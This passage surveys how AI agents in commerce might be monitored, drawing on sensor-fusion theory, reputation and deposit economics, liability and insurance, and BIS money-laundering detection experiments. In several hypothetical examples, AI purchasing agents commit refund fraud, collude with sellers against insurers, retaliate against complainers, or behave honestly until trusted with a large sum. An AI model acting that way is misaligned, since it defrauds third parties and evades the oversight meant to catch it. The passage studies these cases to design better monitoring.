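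Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, give similar reasons for local processing in radar and sonar networks: less data to transmit, greater reliability, lower cost and perhaps a faster response when background conditions change. They note that a centre performs worse with partial information than with all of it, but that good processing at the sensors can make the loss small.

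### Combining one-bit reports

Engineers have worked out how a centre can make decisions when each observer sends it very little information. Tenney and Sandell were the first to study this problem, in 1981, according to Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* (1993). In the standard version, several sensors observe the same event, such as a possible aircraft. Each sends a short message, often a single "yes" or "no" bit, to a fusion centre that makes the final decision. If the sensors' observations are independent given the truth, the best procedure is for each sensor to calculate its likelihood ratio and report "yes" when the ratio passes a threshold.

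The fusion centre should not simply count votes. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived a rule that weights each report by the reliability of its sender. For a reporter with recall R and false positive rate F, a "yes" adds ln(R/F) to a running total and a "no" adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − F)), which is normally negative. The centre raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold that depends on how rare the event is and how costly each error would be. The weights for three reporters who might watch purchasing agents look like this:

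| Reporter | Recall | False positive rate | Weight of "yes" | Weight of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 90% | 1% | +4.50 | −2.29 |
| Attentive seller | 60% | 30% | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| Seller who complains about half of all buyers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

With one wrongdoer in 10,000, the total must exceed 9.21, the natural logarithm of 9,999, before guilt is more likely than innocence. Two independent automatic checks that both return "yes" bring the total to 9.00, which corresponds to the 45% precision calculated earlier. A complaint from one attentive seller raises the total to 9.69 and the probability of guilt to 62%, while a complaint from the seller who objects to half of all buyers leaves both unchanged.

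When all reporters are equally reliable, the rule reduces to counting "yes" reports, but the number required is rarely a simple majority. With fourteen attentive sellers, all fourteen must report "yes". With 300, the centre needs 142 such reports. An honest agent would attract about 90 and a wrongdoer about 180, so chance would rarely put either on the wrong side of 142. Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* that the probability of error falls exponentially as independent sensors of the same kind are added. He also showed that, with two possible answers and one-bit messages, giving every sensor the same threshold works as well as any other arrangement once there are enough sensors. Using a single complaint form for all sellers may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

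The wording of the form matters more. In the example of the fourteen refund claims, each seller puts the probability of fraud at 0.02%. If the form asks whether the seller believes the agent committed fraud, all fourteen will answer "no" and the centre will learn nothing. The form should ask for suspicions too weak for a seller to act on alone. Tsitsiklis makes the general point that the messages most useful to the centre can be very poor as local decisions.

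Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, report that in most detection problems the first few bits of a sensor's measurement carry most of the useful information. If the first bit carries more than half, then for a fixed amount of total communication it is better to have many sensors sending one bit each than fewer sensors sending detailed measurements. But a monitor of purchasing agents cannot add sellers at will, because each agent deals with a limited number. It may have to ask each seller for more detail, such as how badly a part was scratched.

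Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, describe such graded reports as a compromise between one bit and the full measurement. They also describe "censoring", in which sensors stay silent when unsure, which saves communication with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary complaint systems are similar, except that silence has no single known meaning, because a silent seller may have been satisfied or may never have opened the box.

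Observers can also combine reports without a fusion centre. Abdelkader and colleagues judge that central fusion is generally the most accurate but creates a single point of failure. A network of sensors that exchange reports with their neighbours can keep working after losing any one sensor, but the sensors need several rounds to agree. Passing a verdict along a chain, as sellers might pass on a warning about a buyer, works poorly at scale. Viswanathan and Varshney report that the chance of missing the event shrinks much more slowly in a long chain than when every sensor reports to one centre, and that a broken link does considerable damage.

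### Unknown reliability and linked evidence

The weighting rule requires each reporter's recall and false positive rate, which the centre often does not know. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates them by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined verdict of the others, using only verdicts that seem reliable. This works badly if the others tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine sellers use the same model to read refund emails and the tenth opens the boxes. When the model misses a new kind of fraud, the tenth seller will be right but will disagree with the other nine, so the centre will lower that seller's weight.

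*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends Chair and Varshney's formula to correlated reports. But the extended formula uses the correlations among every pair, trio and larger group of reporters. For fourteen sellers, that makes 16,369 correlations among honest agents and as many again among wrongdoers, far too many to estimate from a handful of proven frauds.

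Deciding what each observer should send is harder when the evidence lies in the connection between records. Suppose the repair shop's agent sends two sellers the same photograph of a broken chain. Each seller sees a convincing picture and reports "no problem", and no weighting of those two reports can reveal the fraud. Tsitsiklis notes that when observations are not independent, finding the best reporting rules is NP-hard even for two sensors, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. If the sellers instead send the photographs, or digital fingerprints that reveal identical files, the centre only needs to compare them.

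## Incentive theory: reputation, complaints, deposits and liability

Sellers can pool their evidence only if they bother to report it, and they would have less to report if the repair shop had good reasons not to cheat. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly among human traders. With AI agents, the incentives act mainly on the principal, the agent's owner, because financial losses don't deter software. An owner who stands to lose money will write stricter instructions, check the agent's work more often or choose a better agent, even if the owner never intended any fraud.

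### The value of future business

Suppose the shop makes $10 of profit each time it deals with a particular seller, and the seller will never deal with it again if it cheats. The shop then has to weigh what it gains by cheating once against all the profit it would lose later. Economists value later profit with a discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar from the next deal is worth today. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the next deal may never happen. If δ is 0.95, the next deal is worth $9.50 today, the one after it about $9.03, and so on. The total is:

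L = 10 × δ/(1 − δ) = 10 × 0.95/0.05 = $190

Cheating is unprofitable if the one-time gain is no more than L. The prospect of future business should therefore stop the shop from inventing a $150 refund claim, but not from disputing the $900 charge for the wheels. This result is sensitive to δ. If δ is 0.8, L is only $40. An agent that someone sets up for one large order and then deletes has almost no future business to lose.

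The calculation also assumes that the seller recognises the shop when it comes back. Suppose the shop can return under a new name, and sellers are wary enough of newcomers that its first five deals bring no profit. The cheat then loses only those five profits:

L = 10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ $43

### Cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much replaceable names harm a whole community. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

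Players with permanent names can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated without cause in the previous round. But when new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new one and pass for a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one vandal, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

What does work is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates while established players sometimes cheat them, so starting again is never free. If a share α of the players leaves in each round and new players replace them, the average score is:

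1 − α/(2 − α)

With a tenth of players leaving each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers therefore lowers payoffs when names are easy to replace, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss. The loss grows with turnover, which matters for AI agents because people can create and delete them easily. When a quarter of players leave each round, the average payoff falls to about 0.86.

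An entry fee for each name could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat would also keep out some honest people with little money. They prefer to give each person a single pseudonym that cannot be replaced, an early idea related to identity binding.

A cheat can also create many false identities at once to distort a rating, a vote or a record, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose twenty real sellers give the repair shop an average of three stars out of five. If its owner sets up eighty false sellers that each award five stars, the average rises to 4.6. At fifty cents per identity, the attack costs $40. The same false sellers could also post complaints about a rival shop.

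*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft, is the standard paper on how one party can pose as many. One defence is to make each identity perform a demanding task, such as a hard computation, but a party with a hundred times the minimum computing power can then pass for a hundred participants. Another is to let existing members vouch for new ones, but this fails once enough existing members are fake. Douceur concluded that, without a trusted central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, for example that all participants have similar resources and face the tests at the same moment. This is a serious difficulty for purely distributed monitoring, because three hundred sellers can judge an agent independently only if someone can establish that they are three hundred separate parties.

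### Deposits and the chance of detection

Sellers do not catch every cheat. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that someone detects it, and D a deposit that the shop forfeits on detection. If the shop keeps its gain either way, cheating does not pay when G ≤ p(L + D). The deposit therefore has to be at least:

D = G/p − L

For a gain of $500, the required deposits are:

| Chance of detection | Names are replaceable (L = $43) | Names are permanent (L = $190) |
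|---|---|---|
| 100% | $457 | $310 |
| 50% | $957 | $810 |
| 10% | $4,957 | $4,810 |
| 1% | $49,957 | $49,810 |

Permanent names lower the deposit by $147 in every row, while raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% lowers it by $4,000. For large frauds, better detection therefore lowers the deposit far more than permanent names do. Permanent names matter more for small frauds. With a gain of $80 and a 50% chance of detection, a shop with a permanent name needs no deposit, but one that can change its name must deposit $117.

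Deposits cost honest owners money. If the shop buys once a week and could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, locking up $957 costs it about $96 a year, or 18% of its $520 profit from these deals. Someone also has to rule that misconduct occurred before anyone can take the deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer simple entry fees partly because deposits need a central authority, which many internet users distrust.

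The size of the deposit can depend on the agent's record. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose this for a market in which AI agents bid for programming jobs. In their example, an agent has completed 500 debugging jobs but only ten security audits, and only automated scanners checked those audits. The agent would have to put up a larger deposit to take on an important audit, or might not get the job. Judging an agent's record separately for each kind of work is more sensible than giving it a single score. The design still depends on honest verifiers, and Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and verifiers could agree to approve bad work. They suggest choosing verifiers at random, but they have not tested the design.

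### When a good reputation increases temptation

The formula treats the gain from cheating as fixed. In practice, sellers may let a shop with a spotless record place bigger orders and pay later, so a good reputation increases both what the shop could steal and what it would lose by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on Friedman and Resnick's work to study this problem in markets for AI agents.

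In their model, a higher rating and a longer record both bring an agent more business. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business, while a cheat can steal a share θ of it once. The discount factor is β. If reputations change very slowly and there are no deposits, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive, compared with honesty, when:

θ > f/(1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. In the main numerical example, the fee is 6% and a cheat can steal 70%. At a β of 0.95, the fees are worth 120% of the business, which is more than a cheat can steal, so a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. At a β of 0.90, they are worth only 60%, which is less than a cheat can steal, so a better reputation increases the temptation. An agent could then behave perfectly on small jobs and steal the first large sum it is trusted with, and a rating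 built on the small jobs would give no warning.

Gatta and colleagues also found that forcing a cheat to start again from almost nothing generally deters more cheating than letting it keep its damaged name, because a damaged name still has a long track record that attracts customers. Replaceable names are therefore most dangerous where newcomers are treated generously.

In the simulations, with a β of 0.90, raising the deposit towards 30% of the business handled eventually made cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation. But larger deposits also reduce the profit from honest work, which can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality. These results are theoretical and not based on market data. The model also leaves out fake ratings and assumes that a cheating agent always forfeits its deposit. If detection failed half the time, a given deposit would deter only half as much.

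### How news of a cheat spreads

One seller's refusal to deal costs the shop $190, but the loss grows if other sellers hear about the fraud. If twenty sellers each offer the same future profit and all would stop dealing with a known cheat, the loss is $3,800. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $1,900, which deters a $500 fraud without any deposit.

The most famous historical example is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on overseas agents that courts could do little to control. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) uses surviving documents to argue that the merchants formed a coalition that used reputation to keep agents honest. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a letter from a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, who complained that his unpaid creditors were ruining his name with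 letters that had "reached everyone".

A boycott works only if merchants are willing to pass up a useful agent. In the coalition model, it is in their interest to refuse a known cheat because he would need higher pay to stay honest. An agent with a good reputation expects plenty of future work, so moderate pay is enough to keep him honest, while a known cheat expects little and has less to lose. Sellers of bicycle parts have a weaker reason to refuse the repair shop, because each refusal loses them a sale.

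Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this history. Their paper, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reports no evidence of a closed coalition and argues that the traders combined reputation with formal courts. Greif's reply, *The Maghribi traders*, rejects their empirical claims but notes that he had always acknowledged some use of courts. The case is therefore poor evidence that reputation can work alone.

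In a large market, people may not know enough to boycott the right person. One theoretical answer is contagion, in which a player who meets a cheat responds by cheating every later partner, so that cheating spreads through the community (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019). Fear of that collapse keeps everyone honest. Contagion would be a terrible way to govern AI agents, since a single faulty agent could set off the collapse. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, argues that in more realistic models, which allow for some uncertainty about the other players, communities need to punish individuals, and that this takes a lot of information and communication.

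*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), by the economist Michihiro Kandori, proves that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members if each participant carries a label that a systematic rule updates. The label could be a reputation, membership or licence. Strangers only need to read it, but someone has to keep it accurate.

### The law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled an institution that could do this. They drew on the law merchant, a body of commercial law that medieval merchants developed, and on the trade fairs in the French county of Champagne. In the model, no two traders meet twice. Without shared records, everyone cheats, because cheating doesn't affect a trader's later trades.

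The solution is a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A trader who asked and was then cheated can complain, at a cost C. The judge decides the case and may award damages J. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and later traders will not deal honestly with them.

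Let an honest deal be worth 1 to each trader, and let cheating an honest partner be worth a. Paying the damages costs the cheat f(J), which can exceed J because some value may be lost in the transfer. The system keeps everyone honest if:

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (a − 1) and f(C)

The left-hand side is the value of the future trade a cheat would lose by refusing to pay, so the damages cannot exceed it. The damages must also cancel the gain from cheating and at least cover the victim's cost of complaining. In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating is worth as much as seven honest deals, a query costs a third of a deal's profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Even so, the system works if δ is at least 0.9.

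In this hybrid design, traders notice and punish misconduct, while a central body judges disputes and keeps records. A register of AI agents could work the same way. A seller's software would look up the shop's agent before accepting an order, at almost no cost. The rule that only traders who made a query may complain is also worth copying, because it gives sellers a reason of their own to check.

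The cost of complaining is harder to reduce. If a seller needs half an hour to document a false $4 claim, and that time is worth $15, the award has to be at least $15 to make complaining worthwhile. The model also assumes that the judge always discovers the truth, which is optimistic in a dispute over whether a part was scratched when it left the warehouse. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats from judges who demand bribes from honest traders.

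The historical evidence does not show that such a system can work without a state. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran courts at four levels and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. This finding does not affect the model's logic, but it removes the model's best-known example of private enforcement.

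Official punishment can make a boycott counterproductive. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, models specialised enforcers who punish only because they benefit from a cooperative society. If their punishments are effective enough, it is best for them to punish an offender once and for everyone else to resume cooperating immediately. Adding a boycott would reduce the future cooperation that motivates the enforcers. If the enforcers are weaker, some community punishment helps. In both cases, the community disciplines enforcers who fail to punish by withdrawing its cooperation. For AI agents, this suggests that sellers might do better to leave a platform that tolerates fraud than to keep boycotting a shop that the platform has already punished.

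### Complaints and patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to oversee government departments. In "police patrols", Congress inspects a sample of what departments do. In "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to object. The paper argues that Congress prefers alarms and has good reason to. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time on officials who have done nothing wrong and still misses violations outside the sample. Alarms direct its attention to people's grievances and leave much of the work and expense to those who complain.

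The argument applies well to the $900 wheels but poorly to the 300 false claims of $4. Suppose a patrol inspects one claim in a hundred at random and recognises half of the false claims it inspects. It has a 0.5% chance of catching any particular false claim, but a 78% chance of catching at least one of the 300. Patrols are therefore much better at catching an agent that repeats small frauds than one that commits a single large fraud.

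Complaints can also fail because the victim fears retaliation. Wolitzky notes that when both sides rate each other, a cheated party may keep quiet to avoid a bad rating in return. eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in 2008, probably for this reason. An AI agent could worsen the problem by automatically retaliating against every seller who complains.

### Liability, regulation and insurance

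Courts respond to harm after it happens, and regulators try to prevent it in advance. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four conditions for choosing between them.

Liability works best when the people who are liable know more about the risk than the regulator does, because it lets them use that knowledge to decide which precautions are worthwhile. A repair shop owner who uses an AI agent knows which customers ride hard and need better brakes, but knows very little about how the language model fails. The developer, or a regulator that collects incident reports from many firms, may know a lot more about that. This difference favours making the developer liable for faults in the model and the owner liable for bad instructions.

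The next two conditions are whether the wrongdoer can pay for the harm and whether they are likely to be sued. Suppose certified brake pads cost the shop an extra $200 a year, while uncertified ones carry a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an injury that costs $1 million. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, so the certified pads are well worth the extra $200. If victims sue successfully half the time and the shop can pay in full, its expected liability is $500, so it still has reason to buy certified pads. But if the shop has only $60,000, its expected liability falls to $30, and uncertified pads become more profitable. A rule that agents may buy only certified brake parts would prevent this, and software can check every order against it.

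Shavell's remaining condition is administrative cost. Liability costs nothing to administer until someone brings a claim, whereas a regulator has to check people who would never have caused harm. For software agents, automatic checks can shrink this difference if the rule is simple, but a regulator that wanted to review every bargaining email would still spend a lot. Shavell thought society should often use liability and regulation together.

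Insurance can partly solve the brake pad problem. If the law requires the shop to carry enough insurance to cover a $1 million injury, the insurer expects to pay $500 a year for a shop that uses uncertified pads. It can charge that amount plus its own costs and offer a discount for certified parts, so that the premium reflects the shop's risk.

But the price is only as accurate as the insurer's information. Friedman and Resnick point out that insurance brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the insurer cannot tell which pads the agent buys, every shop pays the same premium and none saves money by being careful. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the owner, raise the premium after a claim, or demand access to the agent's purchase records, which makes the insurer a central monitor for its customers.

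AI agents also pose an unusual problem for insurers because so many run on the same model. If 10,000 shops each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims that year. But a fault in a model shared by thousands of agents could produce thousands of claims at once. The insurer would learn very little about that risk from a few years of low claims, so it might set the premium too low for a long time.

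### Harm outside the deal

Reputation, deposits and complaints all depend on someone who knows about the harm and wants to report it, which the seller of the uncertified brake pads does not. Collusion is even harder to detect. For example, the repair shop's agent might claim that a chain arrived broken, and the seller might falsely confirm this so that the two can split the payout from the courier's insurer. The seller's word, which would be the best evidence against the shop in an ordinary refund fraud, then supports the shop's claim.

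A shop that colludes with a seller loses no future business, because the seller will keep dealing with it. If the only threat is an insurer that audits one claim in a hundred and recognises every false claim it audits, the deposit formula requires $50,000 to deter a $500 gain. Adding more sellers does not help if they all profit in the same way, and their good ratings would make the shop look safer.

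Liability to third parties is the usual reply. The injured pedestrian can sue even though they never dealt with the agent, and the threat of a suit gives the owner a reason to care about people outside the deal. Liability works best when the harm is large and easy to trace, but the pedestrian would have to discover that the pads made the brakes fail and that the shop's agent chose them. If agents cause a thousand people to lose $2 each, nobody has a reason to sue alone. A group action or a public prosecutor can combine such losses, but only if someone notices them first.

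Another response is to pay people who report. The US False Claims Act, for instance, can give a private person up to 30% of what the government recovers from a fraud they expose. A reward can break up collusion if it is worth more than continued silence. If the seller expects to make $10 from each future false claim and has a discount factor of 0.95, the reward has to exceed $190 plus any penalty the seller would face for its own part. Authorities therefore often offer leniency to the first member of a conspiracy who confesses.

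Rewards also attract false reports. If collusion is rare, these could far outnumber the true reports, as false alarms do in automatic checks. The authority could require a deposit from accusers and keep it if they lied, but this would discourage honest people who are short of money or proof.

A reward can only work on someone who knows what happened. If the shop's agent and the seller's agent settle the false claim between themselves, each owner may see only a routine payment and have nothing to report. The courier's insurer could still find the fraud by comparing claims from many shops, but it would have to search without a complaint to guide it.

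## Controlled experiments in finance: pooled and separate detection of money laundering

Banks have much the same problem as the courier's insurer. Money laundering (hiding where criminal money came from) rarely produces a complaint, because the sender and receiver of each payment both want it to go through. Banks therefore have to search for it, and researchers have measured how much more they find when they search together.

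Money laundering is a close test of central against distributed monitoring because launderers deliberately spread their activity across many observers. In "smurfing", they break a large sum into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules. In "layering", they pass money through accounts at several banks, often using money mules, who move criminal money through their own accounts, sometimes without knowing it. A mule's bank sees a customer receive a payment and soon send most of it on, but many tenants do the same when they get paid and then pay their rent. Launderers are also rare, as harmful AI agents probably are, and there are too many accounts for people to review each one.

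Nobody can calculate a real bank's recall, because the number of launderers it has missed is unknown. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has therefore run two experiments on synthetic payment records in which its researchers planted launderers. The benefit of pooling appeared quite different in the two experiments.

### Project Aurora

The first experiment, BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. It used a statistical model of real payment behaviour to map who pays whom, then generated payments along those links. Each record held only basic facts, such as the payer, payee, amount, time and payment method.

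The researchers then added smurfing and layering schemes. A typical layering scheme moved money from one account through widening, then narrowing, layers of other accounts until it reached a single account. The sum shrank slightly at each step because the mules took a cut.

BIS compared how well fixed rules, of the kind many banks use, and four machine learning models detected these schemes. The best was a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so it can classify an account partly by the accounts around it. The network found about 80% of the launderers when all six countries' records were pooled.

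Real banks could not share those records unprotected, so BIS also tested ways to protect them. It first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, but the encrypted records were too large to process even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. BIS then encrypted only personal details, such as account identifiers, and added random noise to the payment data. Pooling these protected records across borders found about 75% of the launderers, so protection seems to have lowered the detection rate by about five percentage points.

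BIS compared this with national pools, with federated learning among individual institutions, and with a hybrid in which each country pooled its own records and the countries trained a shared model by federated learning. The results were:

| Arrangement | What institutions share | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siloed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
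| Siloed machine learning | Nothing | More than 50% | About 40% |
| Federated learning | Model updates | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| National pooling | Protected records, within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Hybrid | Protected records within each country, model updates between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| Cross-border pooling | Protected records, across all six countries | About 75% | 80% |

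BIS concludes that cross-border pooling detects launderers three times as well as current monitoring. This figure compares machine learning on pooled data with rules that each institution applies to its own data, so it combines the effect of sharing data with the effect of better software. An institution that replaced its rules with machine learning and shared nothing would find more than twice as many launderers. Cross-border pooling would then raise the share of launderers found by less than 25 percentage points, and national pooling by less than ten.

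These differences are approximate because BIS gives the siloed machine learning result only as a multiple of the rules' 25%, and its multiples are not always reliable. BIS writes in its summary that the hybrid found almost twice as many launderers as the rules, but the hybrid's 70% is 2.8 times the rules' 25%.

Pooling made a clearer difference to false positives. Suppose siloed rules catch 25 of 100 launderers and raise 1,000 false alarms, or 40 for each launderer caught. Cross-border pooling would catch 75 with 200 false alarms, or fewer than three for each launderer caught. Federated learning would catch nearly 70 with 600 false alarms, or almost nine for each.

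This mixed result is probably because institutions that use federated learning share a model but not their records. The shared model has learned from schemes in all six countries, which may be why it found more launderers than the national pools did. But each institution applies the model only to its own records, where a mule passing on money can look identical to a tenant paying rent. Telling them apart requires the next bank's records, which show whether the money went to a landlord or to another mule.

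The same limitation affects what investigators can do with an alert. An institution using the federated model might close one mule's account without learning which accounts came before and after it in the chain. With a national pool, investigators could trace the chain as far as the border. They would need the cross-border pool to follow it from country to country, which matters if they want to find whoever organised the scheme.

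### Project Hertha

BIS's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England, is a fairer test of what a central view adds, because the banks and the centre used the same kind of machine learning model. It is also larger, with 308 million transactions over one year among 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. BIS trained AI models on anonymised bank data to generate realistic customers, and adjusted the results to match British payment statistics. It then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, designed from published reports and expert advice. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, meaning they took part in a scheme.

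Each bank had all the data on its own customers, including their cash deposits and card payments. The centre was the operator of the payment system that carries transfers between banks. It could see transfers among all eight banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. So a bank might notice a student suddenly depositing large amounts of cash, while the operator might notice forty accounts at different banks paying the same person.

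Each method had to flag the riskiest 1% of accounts, so that none could find more launderers simply by raising more alarms. They found these shares of the illicit accounts:

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: similar cases in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New: no similar cases in the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

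Because about 1% of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1%, overall recall roughly equals precision. Among 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them illicit, the banks alone would flag 440 illicit accounts and 560 legitimate ones, compared with 490 and 510 with the operator's help. BIS calls the gain a "material, but small improvement".

The gain was eight percentage points for new types of scheme and five for known types, but all the methods performed poorly on new types. BIS also measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model ranks illicit accounts above honest ones at every cut-off. For new types, average precision rose from 0.12 to 0.15 when banks used the operator's findings. According to BIS, banks and other firms in the industry consider anything above 0.30 high for this kind of task.

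Collaboration improved detection most for schemes that used many accounts at different banks. In these schemes, one account paid many, many paid one, or many paid into a central account that then paid many others. Collaboration doubled the detection accuracy for some schemes. The operator helped much less with schemes that involved few accounts or that mixed transfers with cash, which it could not see.

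These results help to explain why pooling looked so much more valuable in Aurora. Aurora's headline figure compared pooling with old-fashioned rules, and both of its types of scheme were networks that crossed institutions. Hertha included schemes with little or no network to find, and its banks had information about their customers that the centre lacked. Real monitoring is probably closer to Hertha in both respects.

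### How the banks used the central score

BIS tested three ways for a bank to use the operator's risk scores. Banks that relied on those scores alone found 39% of illicit accounts, compared with 44% when they ignored the operator. The operator had only a small part of the data, so this finding is consistent with the statistical result that a centre with all the raw data need never do worse than local observers. The operator could see that an account had received twelve payments in a day, but not that the customer ran a babysitting group or had opened the account a week earlier with a large cash deposit.

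A second method took the higher of the bank's score and the operator's score for each account. It treated the two scores as equally reliable for every kind of scheme, although they weren't. The third method worked best and produced the 49% in the table. Each bank added the operator's score to the inputs of its own model. The model was trained on past scores and the outcomes of past investigations, so it could learn to give more weight to the operator's score for wide networks and to the bank's own records for cash schemes.

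The operator could also issue fewer but more reliable warnings. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, about 0.2% of those in the test, 5% of the flags were false. When BIS set the operator's model to find as many illicit accounts as it could, the model found 51% of them, but 73% of its flags were false. A bank with few investigators would probably prefer the shorter list.

The centre's disadvantage may shrink as better models extract more from its limited records, though they cannot recover information those records lack. BIS repeated the tests with a deep learning model designed for tables of transactions. The operator's average precision on new types of scheme rose from 0.10 to 0.23, close to the 0.24 that the banks and operator achieved together with the same model. Across all types, the operator still scored lower than the collaboration, at 0.46 against 0.53.

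### Where the labels come from

The largest difference in Hertha was between models trained with labels, which are confirmed past cases showing which accounts were illicit, and models trained without them. With labels, the payment system's model found 39% of illicit accounts. Without them, it found 6%, and well over 90% of its flags were false. Combining the banks' and operator's findings added five percentage points, much less than the 33 points gained from labels.

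A model without labels can only look for unusual behaviour, and most unusual behaviour is innocent. Someone who sells a house, receives an inheritance or pays for a wedding may look more unusual than a careful money mule. Labels helped even with types of scheme that were not in the training data. A model trained on labelled examples of seven types found 31% of the illicit accounts in the other three, while a model that looked only for anomalies found 5%. The new schemes apparently resembled the old ones enough for past cases to help.

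A payment system operator cannot produce these labels itself, because it has no contact with the account holders. To confirm a case, a bank usually asks the customer where the money came from, checks the answer against its other records and sometimes reports the matter to the authorities. BIS therefore proposes a loop in which the operator sends a risk score, the bank decides whether to investigate and reports the outcome, and the operator retrains its model. To get started, the operator could use banks' past fraud reports, information from the police or artificial examples.

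This dependence creates an incentive problem that the experiment left out. Each bank pays for its own investigations, but every bank benefits from a better central model. A bank that never reported outcomes would save money and still receive the scores. Like a seller deciding whether to document a $4 fraud, it may need a rule or a payment to make reporting worthwhile.

Real labels are also much worse than the ones in the experiment. BIS knew every illicit account because it had created them all. A real bank knows only the launderers it has caught, and it may have caught mostly the clumsy ones. A central model trained on the bank's records will treat every undetected launderer as an example of honest behaviour. Pooling labels from several banks helps only if the banks miss different kinds of launderers. A model trained on real labels would therefore probably find fewer than 39% of illicit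 accounts, but poor labels could still be far better than none.

### Swift's trial

Real institutions have also tested federated learning, though with artificial payments. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions, ran a trial with 13 of them using data from ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

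This is a better comparison than Aurora's headline, since both sides used a trained model. But Swift, which would have an obvious role in such a system, did not publish a false positive rate with this result. A model can find twice as many frauds by raising far more alarms, and federated learning did poorly on false positives in Aurora. The result also covers only known frauds, whereas in Hertha the central view helped more with new schemes.

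In a second test, the participants used privacy technology to check with one another in real time for intelligence about suspicious accounts. This could fill a gap in federated learning, because a bank that cannot tell from its own records whether an account belongs to a mule could ask whether another bank already suspects it. Swift announced a further round of tests with real transactions.

### Pooling in practice

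In 2020, the Dutch banks ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search real payment data for patterns that none of them could identify alone, as Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility* reported at the time. TMNL replaced customers' identities with codes and monitored only corporate clients, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*.

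By July 2022, TMNL had sent the banks about 2,000 alerts. PYMNTS's *Banks Pilot Information-Sharing Projects to Reduce Fraud* quotes TMNL's chief executive, Norbert Siegers, from the Wall Street Journal: "the investigation of the alert is still done by the banks". Some alerts led banks to file reports with the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious payments. TMNL could therefore find leads worth pursuing, but the number of alerts does not show how many were right or how many launderers the system missed.

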